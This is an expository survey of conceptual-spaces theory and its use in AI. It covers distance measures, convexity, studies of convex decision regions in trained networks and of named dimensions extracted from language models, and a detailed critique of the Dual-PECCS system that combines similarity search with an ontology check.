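The axes of a conceptual space are quality dimensions, which are ways in which things can be more or less alike, such as temperature, weight or pitch. Dimensions that belong together form a domain. For example, hue, saturation and brightness make up the colour domain. A property such as "red" or "sweet" is a region in one domain. A concept such as "apple" or "dog" combines regions from several domains, with a weight for each domain's importance.

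Distance stands for dissimilarity. Gärdenfors measures it differently within a domain and across domains, and Bechberger and Kühnberger (2017), in *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces*, give formulas for both. Within domain j, the distance between points x and y is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, with a weight wₖ for each dimension k:

dⱼ(x,y) = √( Σₖ wₖ × (xₖ − yₖ)² )

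Across domains, the distances add up, each with a weight vⱼ for its domain:

D(x,y) = Σⱼ vⱼ × dⱼ(x,y)

This is called city-block distance, after cities with a grid of streets, where a pedestrian has to walk along the blocks and cannot cut across them. Gärdenfors chose it because the sum predicts people's similarity ratings better than straight-line distance does when stimuli differ in more than one domain, such as size and brightness. Similarity is then e^(−c × D), where c is a positive constant, so identical points have a similarity of 1, and similarity approaches 0 as the distance grows.

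The L\*a\*b\* colour system gives every colour three coordinates. L\* runs from black (0) to white (100), a\* from green (negative) to red (positive), and b\* from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). Suppose that a system's typical beige is at (63, 13, 32) and its typical yellow is at (80, −20, 94). With all weights at 1, the distance between them is:

√(17² + 33² + 62²) = √5222 = 72.3

Bechberger and Kühnberger make the weights within a domain add up to 1. If each dimension had a weight of one third, the distance would be 41.7, but all other colour distances would shrink in the same proportion.

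Now suppose the system compares a beige cup with a yellow cup that is 10 centimetres taller, and a centimetre of height counts as much as three units of colour. The city-block distance is 72.3 + 30 = 102.3, while the straight-line distance through the combined space is 78.2.

### From prototypes to convex regions

Gärdenfors's best-known claim, Criterion P, is that natural concepts are convex regions in some suitable space. A region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its members. If two shades are red, for instance, every shade between them should be red too. Convexity would make concepts easier to learn, because someone who has seen two red things could infer that the shades between them are also red.

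The geometry also fits psychological findings about typicality. Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s showed that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. They consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, for instance. In a conceptual space, the prototype, or most typical case, is the centre of a concept's region, and typicality falls with distance from it. An exemplar, or single remembered instance, is a point.

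A system can also work in the other direction and derive its regions from prototypes, by giving each new case the name of the nearest one. Under Euclidean distance with fixed weights, the resulting regions are always convex. Take two prototypes p and q, with all weights at 1. A point x is nearer to p when

|x − p|² < |x − q|²

Both sides contain |x|², which cancels and leaves

2x · (q − p) < |q|² − |p|²

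This inequality is linear in x, so the points that satisfy it all lie on one side of a flat boundary halfway between the prototypes. For beige and yellow, the inequality is 17L\* − 33a\* + 62b\* < 5237. A shade at (70, 5, 50) gives 4125, so the system classifies it as beige. With more prototypes, each concept's cell is the overlap of several such half-spaces. Each cell is convex, because half-spaces are convex and so is any overlap of convex regions. Together, the cells form a Voronoi diagram.

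This representation is compact, since one point per concept divides up the whole space. But a declarative layer needs to be able to add one concept without changing the others, and the cells don't allow that. If the system learns a prototype for "mustard" somewhere between beige and yellow, the regions for beige and yellow both shrink, although nobody has told the system anything new about either color.

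The proof also fails for city-block distance, which Gärdenfors recommends for concepts that span several domains. For example, suppose there are two domains with one dimension each, and the prototypes are at (0, 0) and (4, 2). The point (2.8, 0) is closer to the first prototype (2.8 versus 3.2), and so is (0.8, 4) (4.8 versus 5.2). The point halfway between them, (1.8, 2), is closer to the second prototype (2.2 versus 3.8), so the first prototype's region is not convex. The link between prototypes and convex regions therefore holds for properties such as colours, but it can fail for full concepts such as "apple".

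Bechberger and Kühnberger also object that, under city-block distance, convex regions have to be boxes, which cannot express correlations between domains. They define a point as lying between two others if going through it does not lengthen the path from one to the other. Under city-block distance, this is true of every point in the rectangle that has the two points at opposite corners. Suppose a space for "child" has two domains, age and height, and contains a two-year-old who is 85 centimetres tall and a twelve-year-old who is 150. A two-year-old who is 150 centimetres tall lies between them, because the distances of 65 and 10 add up to the full 75. A convex concept of "child" would have to include this point too, so it could not express the fact that older children tend to be taller.

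They propose star-shaped regions instead. Such a region has a central area and contains every point between that area and any member of the region, but it need not contain every point between two members. They build each concept from overlapping boxes that share this central area, so the region can roughly follow the diagonal from small young children to tall older ones. The central area serves as the concept's prototype.

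When the overlap of two concepts is not star-shaped, however, their method repairs it by stretching the overlap's boxes until they meet at a common midpoint. The repaired region may contain points that did not belong to both concepts, so a program could no longer safely infer that whatever is both A and B is A.

### A common language for networks and symbols

Lieto, Chella and Frixione (2017), in *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures*, argue that conceptual spaces can serve as a lingua franca for architectures that combine several kinds of representation. They say that existing hybrids often join their parts in an ad hoc way, and that the geometry of conceptual spaces corrects a characteristic weakness in each kind of representation.

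They fault symbolic systems because logic handles typical cases badly. Suppose a zebra called Pina has polka dots instead of stripes. She is an excellent example of a polka-dot zebra, say 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a poor example of a zebra, say 0.2. In standard fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth, "zebra and polka-dot thing" takes the lower of its parts' values, so it cannot exceed 0.2. Other logics use different formulas, but none lets a conjunction score higher than either part. In a conceptual space, the combined concept is the overlap of two regions. Pina can be near the centre of the overlap and far from the centres of both regions, which matches intuition.

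This advantage holds only when the typical cases of a combination are in the middle of the overlap. Lieto and his co-authors also discuss pet fish. A typical pet is furry and warm and a typical fish is greyish, yet a typical pet fish is none of these. The overlap of the two regions may well exclude fur, but we cannot predict from it that pet fish are often brightly coloured, because that depends on which fish people like to keep.

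The problem with neural networks is that they are opaque. The authors' best example of a more transparent network is the radial basis function network, in which each unit responds most strongly to inputs near one stored point. One can read each unit as a prototype and its response as a measure of the input's similarity to that prototype. They recommend using conceptual spaces to design more transparent networks, but concede that the hidden layers of ordinary networks are hard to interpret. Their argument therefore covers only networks designed this way. Whether other networks develop a similar structure is an empirical question.

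The geometry can also serve some of the purposes of diagrams. "To the right of" is usually transitive: if B is to the right of A and C is to the right of B, then C is to the right of A. At a small round table this can fail, because C may be sitting opposite A. Writing rules for all such cases would be tedious, but a program that stores the seats as positions can check where C sits relative to A. A moving object traces a path through the space, and a program can extend that path to recognise the object when it reappears from behind an obstacle.

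Content would pass more easily from the network to the symbols than from the symbols to the network. A network turns an image into a point, and a program finds that the point is in the "red" region and records the statement that the cup is red. This is anchoring, which links a subsymbolic representation to the symbol that refers to the same thing. In the other direction, the statement that the cup is red identifies only a region, so the system has to guess a point, presumably the prototype. A statement such as "one of the cups is red, but I don't know which" has no obvious location in the space.

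Lieto and colleagues conclude that typicality and composition probably belong in different components. In the systems they cite, conceptual spaces handle fast Type 1 processing and ordinary symbolic representations handle Type 2 processing. Dual-PECCS, which Lieto helped to build, follows this plan. Lieto and colleagues are therefore defending conceptual spaces as a good fast component that connects conveniently to symbols, rather than as a replacement for them.

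### What regions cannot express

Regions can support some deductions. "Every dog is a mammal" means that the dog region lies inside the mammal region, so if Rex is a point in the dog region, he is also a mammal. "And" corresponds to the overlap of two convex regions, which is also convex, but "or" corresponds to their union, which usually is not. For example, the region for "red or green" has two separate parts, and the shades between them belong to neither.

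Negation causes the same difficulty. Two shades on opposite sides of red are both "not red", although the shade halfway between them is red. So "not red" isn't a concept by Gärdenfors's criterion, and it has no sensible prototype. A program can still compute negation easily by checking whether a point is outside the red region.

Conceptual spaces can represent simple relations. To represent "is taller than", a system can use a plane whose axes are the heights of two people. The pairs in which the first person is taller occupy half of the plane, which is a convex region. "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" can likewise be different points if the space has a separate set of dimensions for each participant. Sentences such as "Mary believes that John loves the girl" are harder to represent, because every further participant or embedded statement requires more dimensions, and a conceptual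 space has a fixed number. Recording roles in a vector of fixed size is known as the binding problem and requires other methods.

Abstract concepts raise a similar problem. Gärdenfors's theory allows dimensions that are not perceptual, and some abstract qualities come in degrees, such as how suspenseful a film is. But a debt has a lender, a borrower, an amount and a due date, and it ends when the borrower repays it. No position on a scale of qualities makes something a debt. Much of what an organisation would want in a declarative layer is like debt in this respect.

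Conceptual spaces are also awkward to edit. Suppose a space represents mushrooms by colour and shape, and a user reports that one kind in the middle of the edible region is poisonous. In logic, the user would add one statement, but here the kind cannot be cut out of the region, because neither convex nor star-shaped regions can have holes. The system would need a new dimension, such as the presence of a toxin, and a value on it for every mushroom it already has.

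### How much the convexity criterion rules out

Under Criterion P, natural concepts are convex in *some suitable* space, and whether a concept is convex can depend on the choice of dimensions. Moderately strong colours, whose distance from grey on the a\* and b\* axes is between 20 and 40, form a ring around grey. A red at (30, 0) and a green at (−30, 0) both belong to this class, but the point halfway between them is grey, which does not, so the class is not convex in L\*a\*b\* coordinates. If the axes are hue, saturation and brightness, "moderately saturated" is a range on one axis, and the same colours form a convex region.

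If the dimensions could be chosen freely, the convexity criterion would rule out nothing. Someone could always add a dimension on which members of a class score 1 and everything else scores 0, and a convex region would then contain exactly the members. The criterion is therefore informative only if the dimensions are chosen independently of the class. Cognitive scientists have mostly derived them from people's similarity judgments, which are slow to collect. Lieto and colleagues set aside the question of how a system could acquire its dimensions. They mention word embeddings, which represent word meanings as points, but observe that the dimensions of those spaces are essentially meaningless.

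The claim is also limited to natural concepts, which the philosopher Corina Strößner describes as those that many languages have words for and that people learn without much instruction. "Red" and "dog" qualify, but "overdue invoice" and "controlled substance" do not. Even if every natural concept were convex, a declarative layer would also need many concepts that are not natural.

### Convex regions in trained networks

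The theory would be much more useful to engineers if trained networks already divided their inputs into convex regions. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) developed two ways to measure this in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*. Both apply to one class at one layer of a network and use the network's predicted class for each input, even when it is wrong.

To measure Euclidean convexity, they draw a straight line between the representations of two inputs with the same predicted class. They place ten evenly spaced points on the line, feed these through the rest of the network, and count how many receive the same prediction. If eight do, the pair scores 0.8.

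Graph convexity allows for the possibility that real data lie on a curved surface. The method links each input to its ten nearest neighbours and finds the shortest route along these links between two members of a class. The score is the share of inputs along the route that also belong to the class. A crescent-shaped class can score highly even though a straight line between its tips passes outside the class, while a class in two separate clumps may pass the straight-line test and fail the graph test. In practice, the two scores had a correlation of 0.57.

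The researchers tested five networks that had first trained on data without labels:

| Data | Network | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | data2vec | 1,000 kinds of object |
| Spoken English digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 |
| Wrist movement recordings | a convolutional network | 4 levels of activity |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 topics |
| Microscope images of blood | I-JEPA | 8 types of cell |

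Convexity was well above chance in all five. For graph convexity, chance is roughly one divided by the number of classes, or 25% for the activity data and 0.1% for the photographs. The *Supplementary Materials* to the journal version report that convexity rose from layer to layer in every model. It also generally rose after fine-tuning (further training to predict the labels).

Part of this result follows from how these networks classify. They choose a class by comparing weighted sums of the last layer's activities, which makes the boundaries between classes flat, so the classes in that layer must be perfectly convex by the Euclidean measure. The findings for earlier layers are more informative, as is the finding that graph convexity was below 100% even in the last layer.

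To test Gärdenfors's idea that convexity helps learning, Tětková and colleagues also asked whether the classes that were most convex before fine-tuning were those the network recognised best afterwards. The correlation was 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity. They describe the association as strong, but correlations of this size account for only about 5% of the variation. When the supplement analyses each data type separately, a straight-line fit explains 69% of the variation for activity levels, which have only four classes, but 12% for text, 7% for photographs and less than 1% for speech. *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), the university's announcement of the paper's publication in *Nature Communications*, overstates the finding by presenting it as a general rule that more convex regions make for better learning.

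Convexity may still help designers find concepts without labels. In another experiment in the supplement, 24 clustering procedures sorted 5,000 photographs into groups, and the convexity of the groups correlated at 0.91 with how well they matched the true categories. A standard measure of cluster quality correlated nearly as strongly, at 0.86. In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found that convexity in vision models correlates with how closely the models match human behaviour.

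However, none of these networks contains a conceptual space in the full sense. The experiments found regions, but nobody has yet named the axes of the layers, and the researchers supplied the classes for the main results. A region that can be described only by listing its members does not meet the readability requirement, even if it is convex.

### Extracting named dimensions from language models

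Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025), in *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, start from the axes instead. For example, they want to give every food a sweetness score without asking people to rate thousands of them. One existing method takes a few foods known to be sweet and a few that are not, and uses the direction from one group to the other as the axis. But if the only sweet example is a banana, the direction may partly capture yellowness.

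Their own method describes a prototype in words, such as "a very sweet food". A language model converts this phrase and "food item banana" into vectors. The banana's sweetness is the dot product of the two vectors, which is large when they point in similar directions. Adding a dimension to the space only requires writing another phrase.

An untrained version of this method placed the descriptions and the foods in different parts of the space, so comparing them revealed little. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model on 123 properties, most of them unrelated to taste. For each property, such as "long river", the language model GPT-4o supplied seven examples and four properties the examples lack, such as "short river". Training moved the property's description towards the average of its examples and moved the four other properties away.

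They tested the result on 590 foods by asking which of two was sweeter, saltier and so on. The measure is the percentage of these comparisons that the model gets right, so guessing would score about 50. For Llama3-8B, a small model released in 2024, the average over six taste dimensions rose from 53.5% to 72.4%:

| Dimension | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | 55.6 | 77.6 |
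| Saltiness | 57.6 | 78.8 |
| Sourness | 50.6 | 70.3 |
| Bitterness | 47.1 | 64.4 |
| Umami | 62.1 | 70.3 |
| Fattiness | 48.2 | 72.6 |

This is a large gain from very little data. Accuracy peaked at around 100 to 150 properties, and adding more data of the same kind lowered it. On taste, the method slightly outperformed the much larger GPT-4.1, which answered each comparison directly. GPT-4.1 did far better on facts with definite numbers, such as river lengths and object sizes.

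The scores also measure degree, which comparisons alone do not. Predicted sweetness correlated with people's ratings at 0.75. But some errors show that the label "sweetness" isn't quite accurate. The model rated coffee with sugar as far sweeter than people did and overestimated the saltiness of radish with salt, apparently because of single words in their names. In a test on music, a track by a group called Soul Position scored too high on "transcendence", presumably for a similar reason. A program that reasoned from these coordinates would repeat such mistakes and couldn't detect them from the coordinates alone.

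Negation fails in practice as well as in theory. In a test of 500 recipe questions, the model had to choose the dish nearest to a description. It handled "a quick breakfast for a rushed school morning" but struggled with requests such as "lactose-free" or "without cranberry sauce". Its overall accuracy was 67.6%, while Llama3-8B scored 89.4% when it answered the original questions in words. The language model therefore has much of the necessary information, but the method loses it when reducing each description to a point.

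Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used a reverse dictionary task to study language models without retraining them. In this task, a model reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and has to produce the word "moon". After 24 examples, Llama3-70B gave the exact word 89% of the time. The researchers then took the model's internal vector from just before it answered and treated it as a representation of the concept.

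These vectors behave much like points in a conceptual space. Assigning each object to the category with the nearest prototype was 90.6% accurate, and a method based on exemplars did about as well. The distances between concepts also barely changed when the researchers gave the model different examples. To test for dimensions, they predicted human ratings for 52 category-feature pairs, such as the speed of animals. The median correlation was 0.82, and 48 of the 52 were above 0.5.

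People looked at three pictures of objects and chose the odd one out. The vectors predicted 52% of their choices. Chance is 33%, and disagreement between people limits any method to about 68%. Errors were most common when people had judged by colour or texture. This is awkward for a theory whose standard example is colour, but unsurprising in a model trained only on text.

A more serious problem is that the model may not use this space. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that language models do not necessarily draw on these representations when they generate text normally. The vectors come from a special task, and a good match with human ratings shows that the information is present, but the model may still not use it in other tasks. A designer could avoid this problem by extracting the coordinates and running a separate program on them, but the coordinates would then no longer explain what the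 language model does.

### Sums of convex regions in a vision model

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, suggest why networks might contain something like Gärdenfors's domains. They studied DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. It is a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, and it represents each small patch of an image as a vector.

The argument starts from attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different patches. Each attention head gives the patches non-negative weights that add up to 1, so its output is a weighted average of the patches' vectors and lies in the convex region those vectors enclose. A transformer adds the outputs of many heads, so the possible results lie in a Minkowski sum, the set of all points obtained by adding one point from each of several regions.

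On this basis they propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis. A patch showing a rabbit might combine a position among animals (near "rabbit"), one among colours (near "brown") and one among textures (near "fluffy"). Each group would be a convex region with extreme cases, or archetypes, at its corners. This looks a lot like a conceptual space with several domains. Under this hypothesis, someone editing a network's activations would move them to the rabbit corner and stop, rather than push them ever further in the "rabbit" direction.

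Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They found that straight lines between patch vectors quickly leave the area where real data lie, while routes through neighbouring points stay close to it. This is compatible with their hypothesis, in which only a few groups contribute to any one patch. A sum of convex regions is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. But different patches use different groups, and the union of their sums need not be convex.

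They also found that mixtures of ten archetypes could reconstruct the patches of an image at least as accurately as a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using a few features from a large set. But the ten archetypes were specific to each image, whereas the autoencoder used the same set of features for all images. This limits the archetypes' use in a declarative layer, where a symbol such as "rabbit" must mean the same thing in every image. The argument from attention has the same limitation, since the vectors that a head averages change from image to image.

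Another of their results concerns negation. Some features that the autoencoder found in DINOv2 respond everywhere in an image except on a particular object, and classifiers rely on them. Networks can evidently learn something that works like "not the rabbit", but they do so with a separate detector for each object rather than an operation that could apply to any concept.

If the hypothesis is true, the domains will be hard to identify from a layer, because different sets of regions can have the same sum. A regular hexagon, for example, is both the sum of two triangles and the sum of three line segments. Nobody could tell from the hexagon alone whether the network was combining two qualities with three extreme cases each or three qualities with two each. Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general, and suggest that attention weights and activations from earlier layers might resolve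 it.

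## Dual-PECCS: similarity search checked by an ontology

Conceptual spaces represent typical cases well, and logic supports deduction. *Dual PECCS* (Lieto, Radicioni and Rho, 2016) describes a system that uses both. It takes a short description, such as "the big carnivore with yellow fur and black stripes", and returns the concept that fits, here "tiger". The fast component looks for the nearest match in a conceptual space, and the slow component then checks that match against OpenCyc, a public ontology with more than 230,000 concepts.

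### Several representations of one concept

Psychologists have long argued over whether people store a concept as a definition, a prototype or a set of exemplars. Experiments by Smith and Minda (1998) suggest that some people use exemplars, a few use prototypes, and many use both. The philosopher Edouard Machery therefore proposed that one concept can have several kinds of representation. Another philosopher, Jesse Prinz, had suggested that when people think about a category, they retrieve a representation from long-term memory, which he called a proxytype, to stand in for the category in working memory. He mostly had prototypes in mind. Lieto, in *A Computational Framework for Concept Representation in Cognitive Systems and Architectures*, combined the two ideas under the name "heterogeneous proxytypes".

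The mind stores several representations of each concept and uses only the one it needs. For water, the classical representation is the definition H₂O, the prototype is a colourless, odourless liquid, and an exemplar might be some oddly red water that a person once saw. Someone who sees a bottle of water on a table needs only the prototype, because people don't check water's chemical composition before drinking it.

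Dual-PECCS stores prototypes and exemplars in the conceptual space and classical knowledge in the ontology. "Exemplar" has a loose meaning here, since the exemplars of "tiger" include "white tiger" and "Siberian tiger", which are kinds of tiger rather than individual remembered animals.

The space has nine domains, including size, shape, colour, location, feeding and locomotion. The prototype of a lion, for example, measures 70 by 120 by 200, is beige, lives in a savanna at 40°C with 50% humidity, walks at 10 km/h and runs at 40 km/h. These numbers are easy to read, but the distances between them don't always make sense. Types of movement lie on a scale from 1 to 8: swimming, digging, crawling, walking, running, rolling, jumping and flying. Digging is closer to crawling than swimming is to flying, as the designers intended, but the scale also makes rolling exactly as similar to running as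 walking is.

A later version has twelve dimensions, but only colour, environment, feeding and locomotion have numerical distances. The others, such as parts and function, contain identifiers of other concepts. Much of the fast component therefore resembles a table of features more than it resembles anything a neural network would learn.

### Searching and checking

The fast search works as follows:

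1. Measure the distance from the description to every exemplar, ignoring any candidate on the list of rejected ones.
2. If the nearest exemplar is closer than a fixed threshold, return it and stop.
3. Otherwise, measure the distance to every prototype too, and return the nearest candidate of either kind. If there is a tie, prefer the exemplar.

The distance covers only the dimensions that the description mentions. A second algorithm runs this search and checks its results:

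1. Run the fast search, and keep its first answer for the final output.
2. Use the ontology to test whether the description is consistent with the candidate's concept.
3. If it is, return a pair consisting of the first fast answer and the concept that passed.
4. If it is not, add the candidate to the list of rejected ones and search again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
5. If every attempt fails, classify the description with the ontology alone, starting from "Thing", the class that contains everything. Return the result together with the first fast answer.

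Suppose the description is "the very big fish that eats plankton". The nearest match in the space is "whale". To check it, the program creates a hypothetical class of things that are both whales and fish, and gives it one member. OpenCyc contains these chains of classes:

whale → cetacean → placental mammal → mammal → warm-blooded animal

fish → cold-blooded animal

The ontology also includes the rule that no animal is both warm-blooded and cold-blooded, so the hypothetical class cannot have a member. The program puts "whale" on the rejected list and searches again. The next candidate is "whale shark", which is a fish and passes, so the output is the pair "whale, whale shark". An advantage of using an ontology is that the program can also print the chain of statements behind the rejection, whereas a distance alone would not give the user a reason.

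The check establishes only that a candidate does not contradict the description. In *The Knowledge Level in Cognitive Architectures*, Lieto, Lebiere and Oltramari (2017) report a run on nearly the same riddle in which the second candidate, "Atlantic salmon", also passed. Few people would describe a salmon as the big fish that eats plankton, but nothing in OpenCyc ruled it out.

The algorithm also has no rule for choosing between the two answers in the pair, so whoever uses the system has to choose. The first answer is always the original fast one, even when it has failed the check.

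### Anchoring by shared identifiers

Dual-PECCS links the point for "tiger" in the space to the class for "tiger" in the ontology using identifiers from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and numbers each set. A word with several meanings belongs to several sets, so "bank" the financial institution has a different number from "bank" the flight manoeuvre. Each concept is an empty container with a WordNet number, and its prototype, exemplars and ontology class all have the same number.

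For the conceptual space, the program first assigns WordNet numbers to the words in a description, then copies them to entries with the same names. For the ontology, the researchers followed existing links from OpenCyc to WordNet and Wikipedia. They found 27,823 classes with such links and mapped 12,723 of them (45.7%) to a WordNet number. Direct links to WordNet worked in 59.2% of cases, and links through Wikipedia in 38.7%. Some classes received several numbers, and other links were imprecise because the resources differ in how finely they distinguish meanings.

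The mapped classes make up less than 6% of OpenCyc, but this did not limit the system much in practice because its conceptual space contained only about 300 concepts. The larger limitation is that a shared number links two entries without translating either into the other. For example, linking the entries for tiger does not add to the ontology a statement that tigers typically have stripes, and correcting the ontology does not change the prototype. Someone who edits a concept can easily find its other entries but has to edit each one separately.

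### The riddle test

Lieto, Radicioni and Rho tested Dual-PECCS on 112 riddle-like descriptions written by neuropsychologists, linguists and philosophers. Half were meant to evoke a prototype and half an exemplar. For instance, "the big carnivore with white fur and black stripes" should lead to the exemplar "white tiger".

People's answers served as the gold standard. Thirty volunteers from the university's computer science and psychology departments heard or read definitions and named the concepts aloud as quickly and accurately as they could. Another ten, all doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers in computer science, first studied some exemplars and prototypes. They then named both the concept and the representation that each description brought to mind.

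The researchers ran the system once with descriptions that they had encoded by hand and once with an automatic parser:

| | Encoded by hand | Parsed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Right concept | 100 of 112 (89.3%) | 87 of 112 (77.7%) |
| Right representation, when the concept was right | 79 of 100 (79.0%) | 62 of 87 (71.3%) |
| Both right | 79 of 112 (70.5%) | 62 of 112 (55.4%) |

With hand-encoded input, the system made 21 errors of representation, and in all of them it returned an exemplar where people had a prototype in mind. At most 56 of the riddles called for a prototype, so the system made this error in more than a third of the prototype riddles for which it found the right concept.

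"The animal that eats bananas" shows why. People thought of a monkey in general, but the system returned the roloway monkey, a particular species. The description mentions only feeding, so any monkey whose entry includes bananas matches it perfectly. The search stops at the first exemplar within the threshold and never reaches the prototype. Even if it did, the prototype could at best tie, and the system breaks ties in favor of exemplars. The vaguer a description is, the more exemplars match it, but vague descriptions are where people prefer a prototype.

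This rule is based on experiments by Medin and Schaffer (1978), in which people favoured a similar exemplar when they had one in memory. Lieto and colleagues conclude that psychologists need to study what people do when a description could apply at several levels of generality. An easier fix for an engineer would be to prefer the prototype whenever several exemplars of the same concept match equally well.

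The concept scores are respectable, but the test was not very demanding. The researchers chose the dimensions of the space to suit these riddles, so the results give little indication of how the system would handle descriptions from another source. *A Common-Sense Conceptual Categorization System Integrating Heterogeneous Proxytypes*, an earlier paper by Lieto, Radicioni and Rho, reports 95.6% with hand-encoded input and 85.6% with parsing on a set of 90 riddles. Both figures fell by six to eight points when the set grew to 112.

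The space could not represent abstract concepts at all. In *A Knowledge-Based System for Prototypical Reasoning*, Lieto, Minieri and colleagues (2014) tested a predecessor that had prototypes but no exemplars. They could not encode "the place where kings, princes and princesses live in fairy tales" (a castle) or "giving something away for free to someone" (a gift), because the space lacked features for such information.

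The task is also narrow. Dual-PECCS only categorises, picking one concept per description. It does not combine facts about several things, plan, or draw conclusions from the category it has found, and these are the main reasons to have a declarative layer.

### How much the ontology contributed

Lieto, Lebiere and Oltramari also tested each component on its own. With automatic parsing, the fast component alone gave the expected answer to 87 of the 112 riddles, the same score as the full system. Queries to the Cyc ontology alone gave 2 expected answers, and queries to DBpedia, a structured version of Wikipedia, gave 3.

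The ontology confirmed the fast component's first answer in 111 cases and rejected it in one, the plankton riddle, where the fast component answered "whale", as people had. All 25 of the fast component's unexpected answers therefore passed the check. Lieto and colleagues acknowledge that, for common-sense retrieval, the improvement from the slow component is "very limited".

Their explanation is that typical knowledge is enough for these riddles. They predict that the ontology would do much better on concepts with strict definitions, as in mathematics, where "a polygon with three corners and three sides" can only be a triangle. This is plausible, but the ontology could identify such concepts alone, so these cases would not show that combining it with similarity search is useful. A better test would use descriptions where the most similar candidate is wrong and a known fact excludes it, and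 would judge answers by literal truth. On the plankton riddle, the check applied the zoological meaning of "fish" while the people who answered were using the word loosely, so whether "whale shark" is an improvement depends on what the answer is for.

The 2014 predecessor provides slightly better evidence for the check. Lieto and colleagues built a small ontology of animals that followed everyday categories and tested it on 27 descriptions. The fast component alone gave 25 expected answers, and the two components together gave 26. The extra one was for "the big herbivore with antlers". The fast component ranked the right animal third, and the check eliminated the two above it. When they switched to OpenCyc and 56 new descriptions, the system scored 44, and the check did not improve the result.

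The second experiment also revealed an error in OpenCyc. The expected answer for the description "an intelligent grey fish" was "dolphin", which the fast component returned. The check should have rejected this answer, as it did "whale", but OpenCyc wrongly listed dolphins as fish. The mistake did not lower the score because people had also answered "dolphin", but the reliability of a deductive check generally depends on the accuracy of the statements it uses.

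OpenCyc, the declarative layer, has the usual advantages of hand-written logic, but only one answer in this test depended on it. The layer itself is not new. It is an ordinary ontology that receives candidates from the conceptual space, which contributes none of the ontology's statements.

### The size and uniformity of knowledge

Lieto, Lebiere and Oltramari discuss these results as part of a wider criticism of cognitive architectures, which they call general structures "without a general content". The size problem is that researchers usually give an architecture only the few facts that a particular task needs. Retrieving the right memory from a few dozen is easy, but people have to find theirs in an enormous store, so a model's success with little knowledge is weak evidence that it retrieves things as people do.

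They call the other problem homogeneity. The architectures they review generally store one kind of representation per concept, and none has a general method for resolving conflicts between different kinds. A whale resembles a typical fish but is by definition a mammal, and an architecture that models human concepts should be able to represent both facts. ACT-R comes closest, since it can categorise by prototypes or by exemplars, but the modeller has to choose which.

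Other researchers had already connected ACT-R to Cyc and DBpedia. This gives ACT-R more knowledge, but the knowledge is still uniform, because ontologies mostly record what is true of every member of a class. Roses are typically red, but being red is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a rose, so a standard ontology has no way to represent this. Cyc and DBpedia failed almost completely on the riddles, which supports this part of the argument well.

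Dual-PECCS has the opposite weakness. It combines several kinds of representation, but its large store of knowledge is in the slow component, and the fast component produces nearly all the answers. In effect, the system that scored 87 covered about 300 things. Lieto and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has built conceptual spaces comparable in size to the big ontologies.

*Towards a Unifying Framework for Conceptual Representation and Reasoning in Cognitive Systems* (Lieto, Radicioni and colleagues, 2016) describes the group's attempt to fill the space automatically. Their program takes a word in one of its senses, looks up related terms in ConceptNet, a large network of common-sense associations, discards those that belong to other senses, and sorts the rest into the space's dimensions. From 593 inputs it produced 486 usable exemplars, with an average of 4.9 of the 12 dimensions filled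 in. This saved labour, but people still had to choose the dimensions and write the tables that turn words such as "red" into coordinates. Kumar and colleagues' later method, which uses a language model to score foods for sweetness, needs only a phrase for each new dimension and might fill such a space much faster.

### Moving the system into other architectures

Lieto and his co-authors have connected Dual-PECCS to four architectures. In ACT-R, they added a new kind of memory request, which starts the similarity search if it leaves the concept blank and the consistency check if it specifies one. In CLARION, they assigned the conceptual space to the implicit level and the ontology to the explicit level. This fits CLARION's two-level structure, although the implicit level normally learns from experience, and here it received ready-made dimensions.

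The other two were Soar and LIDA. Soar is one of the oldest architectures still in use and is purely symbolic, using production rules to search through the possible steps towards a goal. The researchers modified its core program so that rules could query the conceptual space and then the ontology. LIDA follows global workspace theory, according to which the mind broadcasts selected information to all its specialised parts. The LIDA version broadcasts the fast answer while the check is still running, so that other modules can start using it. If the check fails and the task is still active, the system can broadcast a correction, but another module may already have acted on "whale" by the time "whale shark" arrives.

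Lieto and colleagues tested the system with the enlarged knowledge base on 111 riddles, and it gave the expected concept for 85 (76.6%). Google found it for 74 and Bing for 67, counting a relevant page anywhere in the first ten results as a success. The question-answering site Wolfram Alpha found it for 3. Search engines were a reasonable comparison at the time, but these results don't show how Dual-PECCS would compare with a language model.

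The researchers see the four ports as evidence that their framework could serve as a common knowledge level for different architectures. They stress that they respected each architecture's constraints and did not merely connect software. But in every case the knowledge and the search algorithm came from Dual-PECCS, and the architecture mainly issued requests and held the results in working memory. Most architectures could probably use a component in this way, so the ports are better evidence that Dual-PECCS is easy to integrate than that the architectures share a theory of concepts.

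### Adding theories and typicality

Resemblance can mislead even when no strict definition is available to correct it. If somebody dyes and trims a dog until it looks like a raccoon, people still consider it a dog, because they have a rough theory of what makes an animal the kind it is. *Heterogeneous Proxytypes Extended* (Lieto, 2019) proposes an algorithm, DELTA, that adds such theories to the fast component. If the usual exemplar search finds no close enough match, DELTA finds the nearest prototype and compares the description with the common-sense theory of that prototype's category. If they fit badly, it switches to the category whose theory fits best.

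Lieto's example is a golden zebra, which is almost entirely white. Its nearest prototype might be a white horse, but the zebra lives in the savanna. That does not fit the theory of horses, so the algorithm chooses "golden zebra". Such theories would give the system a second check, based on expectations that allow exceptions rather than on strict class membership.

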